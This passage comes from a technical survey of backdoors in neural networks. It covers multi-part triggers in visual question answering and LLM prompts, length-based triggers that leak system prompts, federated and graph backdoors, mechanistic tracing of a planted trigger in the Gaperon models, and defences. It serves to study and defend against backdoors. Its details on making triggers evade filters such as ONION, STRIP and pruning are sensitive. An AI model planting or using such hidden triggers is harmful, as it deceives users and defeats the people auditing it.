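A more serious gap is that each proof holds for only one fixed set of input sizes, so an attacker could build a gate that exists only for prompts of one particular length. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise checking every version of the model that will be in service. An operator could limit the number of versions by padding all requests to a few standard lengths. The checker cannot handle models in which the size of an intermediate result depends on the data, or models that run without a fixed graph. It also relies on the compiler to translate the graph faithfully, so it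 would miss a backdoor that the compiler adds.

Users can affect each other through the order of arithmetic, which the graph doesn't specify. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) explains that with standard software for graphics processors (GPUs), the numbers computed for one request depend slightly on which others share its batch, although no content passes between them. Kasa and colleagues found that changing only the shape of the batch shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points in a 16-bit format, though it changed no labels in the more precise 32-bit format. vLLM has a mode that removes this dependence but runs somewhat more slowly. The compiler backdoor of Chen, Peng and colleagues amplified rounding differences of this kind, so a proof about the graph does not exclude a trigger based on them.

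The checker also does not cover side channels such as timing. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a single valid request that made other users wait seconds instead of milliseconds for their first token. The request slowed the shared scheduling loop, which is part of the server rather than the model.

Server software can also mix up users by itself. In 2023, a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles and histories of other people's chats. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, apply information-flow analysis to this problem while the server is running. Their monitor records one owner for each region of GPU memory that holds user data, and blocks any operation that would mix two owners' data. To show the danger, they first took over a vLLM server and made it greet Bob as Alice.

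The monitor reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most 5%, and a version that also protects users from the service provider reduced it by up to 10.7%. That version too leaves out side channels, and Shi and colleagues tested it against compromised server software, not against a backdoored model. Its ownership rule should still block a gate that combines two users' data, whatever the trigger. The rule should also reject a quantization scale computed over the whole batch, so an operator would have to switch to separate scales first.

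## Triggers divided over prompts, modalities and graph relations

The batch gates respond to a single phrase, but an attacker can also design a backdoor to require several signals in the input, such as a patch in an image and a word in the question about it. The attacker can do this with suitable training data alone, without changing the model's architecture. Whether the backdoor actually requires every signal depends on what the model learns from that data.

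### A patch in the image and a word in the question

A visual question answering model takes an image and a question about it and gives a short answer. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) describes backdoors for such models with a two-part trigger, made up of a small square patch in the middle of the image and one extra word at the start of the question. When both are present, the model gives the attacker's answer, whatever the image and question are.

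Models trained only on poisoned examples that contained both the word and the patch generally learned to respond to just one of them, usually the word. The word alone predicts the attacker's answer perfectly in such data, so a model can fit the data without using the patch. The researchers therefore added counter-examples that contained only the word or only the patch and kept the correct answer.

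This was not enough with plain coloured patches. The best colour reached an average attack success rate of 80.1%, but across the colours the word alone activated the backdoor on almost 30% of questions. The likely reason is that the models receive the image only after a separate object detector, trained by someone else and kept fixed, has turned it into a list of objects and their features. The detector never learned to recognise the patch and may distort or drop it, while the word always reaches the model intact.

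Walmer and colleagues then designed patches that the object detector would report clearly. With the best patch, the backdoor succeeded 98.3% of the time when the patch and the word appeared together, and 1.1% of the time when the word appeared alone. The patch alone succeeded less than 0.3% of the time in all of these experiments.

*SoK*, the study of federated attacks described earlier, gives an exact definition of a backdoor that needs all its parts. Let A(S) be the attack success rate when the input contains only the parts in the set S. For a high threshold τ and a low threshold ε, the definition requires

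A(all parts) ≥ τ, and A(S) ≤ ε for every incomplete set S.

If τ is 95% and ε is 2%, the backdoor with the best patch passes on its average figures, and the backdoors with plain patches fail.

A high success rate for the full trigger can hide this failure. In a wider comparison, Walmer and colleagues trained 240 two-part backdoors across ten model designs, along with ordinary one-part backdoors. With plain patches, the two-part backdoors succeeded 77.2% of the time and the patch-only ones 58.6%. A second requirement should make a backdoor harder to activate, so the extra success probably came from models that responded to the trigger word and ignored the patch.

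Larger models learned the combination better. With designed patches, the smallest model responded to the word alone 12.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for one of the largest. Both had a success rate of about 88% with the full trigger.

The researchers also tested whether simple classifiers could recognise the backdoored models from the sizes of the weights in their last layer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.54 for two-part backdoors with plain patches, 0.60 for two-part backdoors with designed patches and 0.61 for backdoors triggered by a word alone. The classifiers did little better than guessing on all three types, and splitting the trigger made little difference.

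### One word in each field of a prompt

Software built on a language model often assembles the prompt from separate fields, such as a fixed instruction and the text to process. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put one common word in each of two fields and trained models to misbehave only when both words were in place.

One of their tasks was to label short messages with one of six emotions. A LLaMA model with 7 billion weights gave the attacker's label to every message with the full trigger. In seven arrangements where a word was missing or in the wrong field, it wrongly gave that label to at most 2.06% of messages. A clean model did so for up to 2.97%, so the incomplete triggers had no visible effect.

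The first counter-examples each contained only one of the words. The models still misbehaved when both words appeared in the same field, even though no training example had this arrangement. They had learned a rule closer to "both words somewhere in the prompt", which is easier for a defender to trigger because the position of the words matters less. Huang and colleagues had to add counter-examples with both words in the wrong places to make the backdoor depend on the fields.

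The number of partial triggers that must not activate the backdoor grows quickly with the number of parts. A trigger with n parts has 2^n − 2 incomplete combinations that contain at least one part, which is 2 for two parts, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten, not counting combinations with misplaced parts. Huang and colleagues tested only two fields and acknowledge that preventing every false activation is hard with too many. An attacker who works only through training data would struggle to teach a network a ten-part trigger, even though a single neuron can compute an AND of ten signals.

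The amount of poisoned data also matters. The table compares the smallest amount tested with three times as much, on the same emotion task. "False activation" is the highest activation rate among the seven wrong arrangements.

| Model | Success, least data | False activation, least data | Success, three times as much | False activation, three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 28.1% | 16.7% | 100% | 2.1% |
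| LLaMA, 13 billion | 70.0% | 24.4% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 50.8% | 39.4% | 96.5% | 2.9% |

With little data, the largest model responded to one word alone almost as often as to the full trigger. More data mostly fixed this, but not steadily. With five times the smallest amount of data, the largest model's success rate dropped back to 50.3%, perhaps because it had learned the counter-examples too well. In another model, halving the number of counter-examples raised the response to the instruction word alone from 3.4% to 35.1%.

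Huang and colleagues also tried combining a coloured square in an image with a word in the instruction. As in the earlier work on visual questions, the image part alone almost never activated the backdoor, while the word alone did so more than 60% of the time in some cases. The two groups used different kinds of model, which makes it more likely that the imbalance is general.

Splitting the trigger words between two fields leaves only one odd word in each, which helps an attacker evade filters that inspect one field at a time. One such filter, ONION, deletes words that make a text much less predictable. It removed none of the trigger words in the instruction and 12.1% of those in the other field. However, if the backdoor strictly requires every trigger word, a filter needs to remove only one to block it.

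STRIP, another defence, mixes an input with clean ones and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. When Huang and colleagues applied it to the images in their visual tests, it caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. They suspect that many answers depend mainly on the question, so mixing the images changes little even for clean inputs. A strict AND could also make STRIP miss triggered inputs, because if mixing spoils the square, the backdoor stops working and the answers vary as they would for a clean input.

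### A word combined with the length of the input

An attacker need not add every part of a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave once the input reached a chosen length. Transformers can detect this length because they receive information about each token's position, which they use to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

One of these backdoors made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. The limit was 64 tokens, but the model revealed the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% of the time at 63, and every time only from 67. Because the backdoor doesn't switch on sharply at 64 tokens, someone who tested slightly different lengths could notice it without reaching the exact limit.

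Wen and colleagues also tested what activated the backdoor. Adding 50 blank positions that the model ignores had no effect on short texts. Artificially tripling the distances between the tokens without changing the text activated the backdoor every time. The model was therefore responding to how far apart the tokens appeared to be.

They then built a backdoor that required both a special word and a minimum text length. The training data covered all four cases: neither condition, the word alone, the length alone, and both. Only the last case had the attacker's output, but the model began to respond to the word even in texts that were too short. The researchers call this "feature dominance". A word is either present or absent, whereas length changes gradually, so a model can reduce most of its training error by relying on the word.

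Adding counter-examples just below the length limit corrected this. The response to short texts containing the word fell to about the level of a clean model, and the backdoor still acted reliably above the limit. The experiment shows that training can fail to produce a true AND even when the data includes counter-examples for each part alone. Walmer and colleagues' results with plain patches support the same conclusion. The experiment covers only one combination of word and length, so it does not show how common the problem is.

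A defender who tests suspicious words only in short prompts would not find the combined trigger, so Wen and colleagues' advice to compare similar texts of different lengths applies here too. However, the combined trigger contains a visible word that a filter might remove, whereas a backdoor that responds only to length has no such word. When the researchers ran ONION at its most aggressive setting against a length-only backdoor, the attack success rate remained 90.5%, and the small drop occurred because ONION made some texts too short.

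A conversation can also reach the length limit without any help from the attacker. In a test of ordinary conversations with a length-only backdoor, the model produced the attacker's type of output in 1% of cases below 500 tokens and 78.1% of cases at 700 tokens or more. In a long conversation, the word alone would therefore be enough to trigger the combined backdoor.

The backdoors of Ma and colleagues, described earlier, also use an ordinary feature as one part of the trigger. In one example, a face-recognition system misidentifies anyone who is smiling and wearing sunglasses as an administrator. The researchers argue that many defences miss this because they assume a trigger works on every image of a given class. A tester who added sunglasses to unsmiling faces would therefore see nothing wrong.

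An attacker can also spread the parts of a trigger over a conversation. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, the triggers are a set of harmless-looking terms, and the model's reasoning gets worse in stages as more of them appear. A separate program in the serving system, not the model, counts the terms and gives the model a hidden token for the current stage. This enforces an "at least m of k" rule exactly, but anyone who inspects the serving software can find the program.

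### Patterns divided only among the poisoners

*DBA* (Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack on federated learning that divides a trigger pattern among malicious participants. Each one adds its piece of the pattern to some of its own training images and gives them the attacker's label. Later, the attacker shows the whole pattern to the finished model.

Here each malicious participant trains the model to treat one piece of the trigger as enough. Nobody trains it to ignore a single piece, as the counter-examples do in a two-part backdoor, so it is unsurprising that single pieces often work alone in the tests by *SoK*. These measurements contradict Ma and colleagues' statement that such a backdoor acts only when all the pieces are present, though that may be the intention.

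*DBA* reported that dividing the pattern made the backdoor more effective, more persistent and harder to detect. It compared several attackers with one piece each to a single attacker with the whole pattern, so both the number of attackers and the division of the pattern changed. *SoK* tested these changes separately in 875 training runs on image classifiers. Adding attackers who all used the whole pattern raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Dividing the pattern among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning.

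Most of the reported advantage therefore came from the larger number of attackers. The layout explains some of the rest. Pieces placed close together, as in the original work, brought no benefit, but pieces placed far apart beat the whole pattern on three image datasets. They also survived better against Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. Their success rate after this defence was 23 points higher than that of the whole pattern.

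None of the 19 attack studies that *SoK* reviews had compared divided and whole patterns with the same attackers. None of 15 other papers that used this attack as a baseline had checked whether single pieces still worked.

### How a graph neural network classifies its nodes

A graph neural network processes graphs of nodes, such as papers or people, joined by edges that represent relationships, such as authorship or friendship. These graphs are separate from the model's computational graph.

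The network classifies nodes through message passing. In each layer, every node collects the activations of its neighbours and combines them with its own. A simple version takes an average:

h_v(new) = φ(W × average of h_u over node v and its neighbours),

where h_u is the current activations of node u, W is the layer's weights and φ is a non-linear function. Suppose a node and its two neighbours have activations of 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2. A new edge to a node with an activation of 10 raises it to 4. One edge can therefore have a large effect, especially on a node with few neighbours. After two layers, each node has also received information from its neighbours' neighbours.

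A heterogeneous graph has several types of node or edge. For example, a citation network may contain papers, authors and research fields. Many models compare nodes of one type using metapaths, which are routes through specified types. The metapath paper-author-paper connects two papers that share an author, and paper-field-paper connects two in the same field.

### A link to one chosen node

In the Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack of Chen and colleagues, the trigger is a connection to one particular node along a chosen metapath. Suppose an attacker wants a model that sorts papers by research area to put certain papers under "databases". The attacker picks an existing paper as the trigger node, connects some of the training papers to it through a shared author, and labels those papers "databases". A model trained on this data learns to associate the connection with the label. The attacker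 can then activate the backdoor on a new paper by adding that author to it, which takes only one edge because the author is already connected to the trigger node.

The attack has two versions. In the first, attackers change the classification of their own nodes. For example, a cryptocurrency account can pass as legitimate by using the same smart contract (a program on a blockchain) as the trigger account. In the second, attackers create a copy of the trigger node and connect it to someone else's node, for instance to make an honest account look fraudulent.

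The researchers tested six models on three standard datasets. The task is to classify papers in ACM, authors in DBLP and films in IMDB. On clean data, micro-F1, a measure of overall accuracy, fell from 90.3% to 88.8% on ACM and from 91.6% to 88.6% on DBLP. On IMDB it rose slightly from a low 57.1%.

Chen and colleagues also corrected a common error in measuring such attacks. Earlier studies often attached triggers to many test nodes at once, but neighbouring nodes influence each other, so one node's trigger could affect another node's label. Chen and colleagues found that as the share of test nodes with a trigger grew, the measured success rate rose or fell depending on the attack and the model. They therefore evaluate every test node separately, with a trigger attached to that node alone. This matters especially for their own trigger, because papers that share an author with the chosen paper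 may also share that author with each other.

Later work found the attack much less reliable. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *HeteroHBA*, compared it with their own attack on three models, using three target labels for each dataset. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results, averaged over their six models, beside those from the later comparison, averaged over models and labels.

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues, attacker's own nodes | Chen and colleagues, other people's nodes | Same attack in the later test | Range in the later test | HeteroHBA |
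|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 87.3% | 89.7% | 54% | 1.5% to 99.6% | 98% |
| DBLP | 93.4% | 92.9% | 34% | 2.9% to 75.2% | 98% |
| IMDB | 83.4% | 88.9% | 64% | 0% to 98.9% | 96% |

Different models explain only part of the gap, because the results also differ for HAN, a model both groups tested. Chen and colleagues reported success rates of 91% to 100% for it with the second version of their attack, while Gao and colleagues measured between 0% and 75.2%. Chen and colleagues also limited the attacker by the number of added nodes and edges, whereas Gao and colleagues used the number of poisoned nodes. If Gao and colleagues triggered their test nodes together, interference between them could also have changed the results. Both groups also had an interest in what they found, since Chen and colleagues were testing their own attack and Gao and colleagues were testing a competitor's. It seems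 that the attack can work very well but depends heavily on the model and the target label.

Even in the original tests, two older attacks did better on IMDB, reaching 88.8% and 87.7%, compared with 83.4% for the version that targets the attacker's own nodes.

### Whether a relational trigger is a distributed one

Childress and colleagues count this attack as an example of a distributed trigger. It does have one property they require, because the added edge does not look suspicious. Authors often write several papers, so one more edge would not stand out in a list.

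However, the attacker adds only one thing. The route between the two papers has two edges, and breaking either would remove the connection, but this is true of any route and does not make the edges separate partial signals. In DBLP, the route has four edges, running from author to paper to conference to paper to author, but the attacker still only has to complete it. Message passing carries the signal through several layers, but it does the same for every other connection in the data. The trigger is therefore relational but does not fit the survey's definition of a distributed trigger.

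HeteroHBA comes a little closer to a divided trigger because its trigger has many parts, including an added node, the node's features and each of its links. For each target, the attacker adds a new node and connects it to several existing nodes that strongly influence the classification. A second model, trained for this purpose, generates the features and chooses the links to suit each target, so the triggers differ.

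It is unclear whether the attack needs every part of its trigger. Its training rewards success with the full trigger and includes no counter-examples with parts missing. Gao and colleagues also tried a version with no new node, which connected the target directly to existing nodes. On ACM, this version succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with two of the three models, but it often failed with the third. Choosing the existing neighbours at random reduced the attack's success, most of all on IMDB. These results suggest that the parts reinforce each other and that some models can do without some of them, as if the parts' effects were added together and the total had to pass only a fairly low threshold.

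Gao and colleagues report that one model's clean accuracy on IMDB was 79.1% before the attack and rose by 24.7 percentage points after it for one target label. That would make the accuracy 103.8%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different baseline.

Federated learning allows a graph trigger to be divided more literally. *SoK* reviews two attacks that divide a subgraph, a small group of connected nodes, among malicious participants who help train a shared graph model. In one attack, two or three of the five participants were malicious. As with image patterns, this division concerns who poisons the data. The review's own experiments used only image patches, so they do not show whether one piece of a subgraph trigger would work alone.

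### Defences that examine the graph

Several defences look for suspicious edges or nodes in the data and do not need to read the model's activations. The simplest is pruning, which removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. Chen and colleagues adapted it to heterogeneous graphs and tested it against the version of their attack that targets other people's nodes:

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, pruning | Clean score, no defence | Clean score, pruning |
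|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 89.7% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| DBLP | 92.9% | 76.9% | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| IMDB | 88.9% | 43.7% | 58.6% | 53.5% |

Pruning did nothing against the attack on ACM, but on IMDB it halved the attack's success rate and lowered the clean score by 5.1 points. E-SAGE, which uses explanations of the model's predictions to find suspicious edges, gave similar results. Chen and colleagues conclude that effective defences leave the models nearly unusable. This is true of a harsher form of pruning, which reduced the IMDB score to 39.4% on a three-class task, but it is too pessimistic about the two milder defences on IMDB. Even so, those defences left the attack's success rate above 40%, which is still far too high.

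Using a more robust model did not help much. The attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time against three designs intended to resist manipulated graphs.

Similarity is a poor guide in a heterogeneous graph, as Gao and colleagues point out, because an author and a paper have different kinds of features even when their connection is genuine. Their alternative compares nodes only with others of the same type. It splits the features of each type into two clusters and computes

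R = distance between the cluster centres / (radius of cluster 1 + radius of cluster 2).

If the centres are 10 units apart and the radii are 2 and 1, R is about 3.3. When R is above 2, the defence treats the smaller cluster as injected nodes and cuts all their edges. It then uses a vote among similar nodes to relabel the nodes that were connected to them.

Under this defence, two older attacks adapted from simpler graphs had success rates between 0.5% and 64%, while HeteroHBA succeeded at least 81% of the time. The test favours HeteroHBA, however, because its designers shaped the injected nodes' features to match those of genuine nodes, and the defence examines these features. The defence would also find little in the first version of Chen and colleagues' attack, which adds an edge between two existing nodes.

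Defences that alter the edges look more promising. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such defences noticeably weaken HeteroHBA, but give no figures. Removing edges can break a trigger that depends on a single route. If a defender randomly removes 20% of all edges, a two-edge route survives 64% of the time (0.8²) and a four-edge route 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Repeating this with different random removals and taking the most common label would often defeat the backdoor on the four-edge route, but not on the two-edge one. Genuine connections are removed at the same rate, so the defender would have to check how much clean accuracy remains.

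If a trigger relies on one chosen node, the defender could also test for it more directly, by removing each node in turn and checking whether an unusual number of other nodes lose the same label. For a graph the size of ACM, this would take about 11,000 runs of the model, one per node. Copies of the trigger node could hide the effect, so the defender would need to remove near-identical nodes together.

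## Trigger circuits spread over heads and layers in language models

Ordinary training can spread a trigger detector over many parts of a model without anyone intending it. The clearest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the training data for researchers to study. One trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, makes the model continue an English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced this trigger through the version with 8 billion weights, where it works 98.9% of the time. They found that many attention heads jointly detect the trigger, but the result then passes through a single place in the model.

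### How a signal moves through a transformer

For each token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In this model the list has 4,096 numbers. Each of the 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, adds to the list twice. First its attention heads add information from earlier positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately, adds its own result. If x is the list at one position, a layer computes

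x' = x + attention(x and earlier positions), then x'' = x' + MLP(x').

Because every component adds to the same list, small contributions from many heads can build up into a strong signal.

No position receives information from later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The model predicts the next token from that position's final list. In these experiments the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so its last token was in this position.

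### Measuring what each component contributes

Kulumba and colleagues used the restoring and removing tests described earlier, with a score that changes gradually. The score, LD, is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. They measured it on a prompt with the trigger, on the same prompt with random noise in place of the trigger, and on the noisy prompt with one component's activation copied from the triggered run. The component's recovery is

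Recovery = 100% × (LD_patched − LD_noise) / (LD_trigger − LD_noise).

The median score was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a gap of 6.4. If restoring one component raised the score from −0.9 to +3.1, its recovery would be 4.0 / 6.4, or 62.5%. A component that raised the score only to −0.7 would have a recovery of about 3%.

### Many heads assemble the trigger

The researchers first restored the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery rose along an S-shaped curve centred on layers 4 and 5. Restoring all the trigger's positions gave almost full recovery from layer 0, so the information was present from the start but didn't reach the last position until about layer 7.

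They then restored each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The largest effect was 2% to 3%, and the ten strongest heads together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the prompt contained the trigger's nine tokens in a scrambled order, every head's effect was close to zero.

The order of the three words matters much less than the order of the tokens within them. Four of the five reorderings of the words still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When the tokens were scrambled across words, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first detect each word and then add up the results, which would make the trigger a sum of three partial signals. But they report no test with a word missing, so two of the three words might be enough.

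The head-by-head test also covers only an eighth of the model's 1,024 heads. It leaves out layers 0 and 17, which turned out to be critical when the researchers blocked access to the trigger tokens in different layers. Restoring one head at a time can miss heads that work only in combination, as in a strict AND, so a head with almost no effect in this test could still be necessary.

Random noise may have distorted the results too. When the researchers replaced the trigger with common English words, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. The researchers' explanation for the gap at layer 3 is that noise leaves the later heads with nothing coherent to read, so they cannot finish assembling the signal. They conclude that the S-shaped curve does not depend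 on the method, but 47% recovery at layer 3 suggests that the model does much of the assembly earlier. They did not repeat the head-by-head test with ordinary words, so the 3% figure may be too low.

### A signal that language probes miss

A linear probe is a classifier that turns a weighted sum of a model's activations into a probability. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes detected ordinary French in every layer. On triggered prompts, their probability for French was near zero in most of the middle and later layers, and near one only at the very end. The signal was already present in those layers, since removing it at any of them stopped the switch to French.

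Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has only two numbers, and the first is 2 for French text and −2 for English. A probe learns to read only the first number. If the trigger leaves the first number at −2 and sets the second to 5, the probe classifies the text as English, but a later layer can still read the second number and switch to French. The two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), which is how the paper's abstract describes the hidden signal.

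The researchers' own check weakens that description. For each of 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the English activations from the French ones to get a direction. These directions were similar across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems best hidden, "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". The probes are also weak evidence about what other probes would find. With 60 training sentences and 4,096 numbers, many different weighted sums would separate the two languages perfectly, and some of them might respond to the trigger.

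Someone who has examples of the trigger can find the signal easily. In *LLM Forensics*, which studies the same model, single sparse autoencoder features at layer 15 separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from both ordinary text and translation requests. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on text that included the trigger.

### The whole signal passes through one position

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the trigger's last position was necessary. In a triggered run, they replaced the residual stream at that position with its noisy version, one layer at a time. The preference for French disappeared whichever layer they chose. When they used ordinary words instead of noise, about 95% of the preference disappeared at the three layers they tested. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the trigger's other eight positions had almost no effect.

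In the last layers, the model's design partly guarantees this because the prediction comes from the last position. The result is more informative at layers 5 and 15, because later heads could have read the trigger again from the other positions but did not make up for the loss. Although the detector is spread over many heads, the model has no other path for the detector's output.

A defender who knows the trigger could therefore ignore the individual heads and act on this one position. But the position also holds everything else the model needs to choose the next word, and corrupting it can produce nonsense. The researchers examined ten outputs from runs with noise, and six contained repeated characters, fragments of code or similar garbled text. They did not measure how much the intervention damages the model's normal French.

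The route ends at the MLP in layer 31, which turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring its output alone recovers about 62% of the effect. The next largest contribution, 22%, comes from the attention heads of layer 17, but it varies widely between prompts and the heads' role is unclear. The early heads act partly through the final MLP, so the same signal can count towards both, and the percentages need not sum to 100%.

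In a narrower intervention described in *LLM Forensics*, removing selected features from the residual stream at layer 15 reduced the rate of French output from 82% to 3%. Features in the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP detected the trigger just as well, but removing them hardly changed the output. This may be because earlier layers had already written the signal into the stream, where it would remain after one later contribution was removed.

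Removing a signal can be much easier than creating one, as with a second trigger that switches the output to German. In one of the best runs, removing selected features reduced German output from 92% to zero. Adding a German feature to ordinary prompts produced German at most 1% of the time across the layers tested. This is probably because German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model needs more than one feature to start writing it.

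### Trigger heads that also handle ordinary language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, mainly studied a later stage, where the model selects an output language. They compared the real triggers with fake ones made of other Latin words, and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct French or German continuation. They also ranked the heads on texts without triggers to find those that normally carry information about the output language.

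They compared the top ten heads in each ranking with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Chance would give an average below 0.01. Many of the language heads also respond to Italian and Spanish, for which nobody planted a trigger, so the backdoor probably uses heads that the model already used to choose a language rather than ones the poisoning created.

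Most of these trigger heads are in the upper layers, and only a few stand out. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger and ordinary French share one prominent head in layer 27 and two in layer 30. This is compatible with a widely spread detector in the early layers, because recognising the trigger and choosing the language are different tasks. The two studies do not fully agree, since Kulumba and colleagues found no attention layer with as large an effect as layer 17, possibly because they used a different baseline and score.

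Lasnier and colleagues find that the trigger signal forms in the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4. Their fake triggers are coherent text, like the ordinary words in the other study's second test, which also pointed to an early start. Noise therefore probably makes the signal appear to form later than it does.

Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that training on so much French gave these models backup routes. A defender who removed the most prominent heads might therefore damage the model's German while leaving the French trigger largely intact.

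### Backdoors that one head can disrupt

Other backdoored models appear to depend much more on individual heads. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights to respond to a trigger word, phrase or paragraph. In one model, they disrupted one head at a time by making it spread its attention evenly over all the text so far. In the layers that mattered most, this cut the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the head and the trigger.

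That range covers three backdoors, two of which the researchers added as part of their defence. For the original backdoor, attack success fell by between 39.8% and 43.2%, whichever head they disrupted. Such a narrow range is odd if particular heads specialise in detecting the trigger. In a second backdoored model, disrupting one head in layer 5 or layer 11 reduced attack success by 97% on average, while in three other layers the average reduction was between 19% and 28%. Disrupting heads had a substantial effect even in layers that were not critical, so flattening a head's attention may disturb the model more generally. The results would be easier to interpret if Lin and colleagues had reported clean accuracy under the same intervention.

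Attention patterns also indicate that a trigger divided over the input can still leave a strong trace in a small share of heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) examines how the words a model generates attend to its prompt, and finds that triggered prompts produce unusually similar attention patterns in some heads of backdoored models. For a composite backdoor like that of Huang and colleagues, which needs a word in each of two fields, the 99th percentile of the similarity scores was 0.930 on clean prompts and 0.995 on triggered ones, where 1 means identical.

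Several differences could explain why one head accounts for 3% of the effect in Gaperon and about 40% in the model that Lin and colleagues tested:

- Gaperon's head-by-head test restores a head, while the other disrupts one. In an AND, only disrupting one would have a large effect.
- Recovery measures a gradual change in scores, while attack success counts only whether the output switches. If the French score led by just 0.3, losing a head that contributed 0.4 would stop the switch, although 0.4 is only 6% of Gaperon's gap of 6.4.
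- Gaperon's developers planted the trigger during the original training, which may have given the model more opportunity to spread the detector than a short period of fine-tuning.

The first two explanations concern measurement, so the models may differ less than the measurements indicate. In preliminary experiments, Kulumba and colleagues disabled single heads in layer 17, but this did not weaken the trigger enough to confirm that layer's role. They report no such test for the early heads that assemble the signal. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines a group of components as necessary if disabling it reduces attack success to exactly zero, and as sufficient if disabling everything else leaves attack success within two standard errors of its original level. Applying both tests to Gaperon's early heads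 would show whether the model needs all of them or only a large enough subset.

### Removing a backdoor by adding others

Lin and colleagues designed their defence for cases where the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender first trains two new backdoors into the suspect model, both with known triggers and the same harmless reply. An extra term in the training objective makes the final-layer activations for the two triggers more similar. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the harmless reply as well. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers are present, which usually removes the response to the unknown trigger too.

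The table gives average attack success rates over the three kinds of trigger.

| Model | No defence | Further training on clean data | Adding and removing backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Average clean accuracy rose slightly in all three models. The defence was weaker against a trigger defined by sentence structure, which still worked 23.1% of the time.

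The new backdoors also seem to change where the old one operates. In the Qwen model, the old backdoor's critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were concentrated. Disrupting a single head in the critical layer then cut the old backdoor's success by 93.6% on average, compared with 40.2% before the new backdoors were added. If this holds more widely, a defender could make a spread-out backdoor easier to disable without first finding its parts. But Lin and colleagues tested no trigger that requires several separate signals, and the two known triggers might not have the same effect on a backdoor that responds only to a combination.

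### Which part of a speech model learns the backdoor

The same question arises in systems built from several models. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied speech systems with three parts: an encoder that turns sound into activations, a connector that converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model. Their trigger, the sound of a typewriter key, made the system produce a fixed sentence instead of a transcript or, in a separate experiment, label the speaker as angry.

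They trained some of the parts on poisoned recordings and kept the others fixed in a clean state:

| Parts trained on poisoned recordings | Attack success, transcription | Attack success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Connector and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Encoder and connector | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
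| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0% | 57.1% |

Any two of the three parts can learn the backdoor without the third, and the encoder can learn it almost as well alone as with the other two. Protecting only one part of such a system during training is therefore not enough.

A finished backdoor is more fragile. When the researchers took one part from a fully poisoned system and trained the other two on clean recordings, the transcription backdoor never worked. The emotion backdoor worked 63.5% of the time with the poisoned encoder, 19.1% with the poisoned connector, and 17.2% with the poisoned language model. The last two figures are close to the one in six expected from random guessing among the six emotions. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the emotion backdoor survives better because a recording can plausibly express more than one emotion, so the false label conflicts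 less with clean training.

### Describing computations that span several heads

If a model spreads one computation over many heads, testing heads one by one may be the wrong way to divide it up. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights instead, with a method called parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

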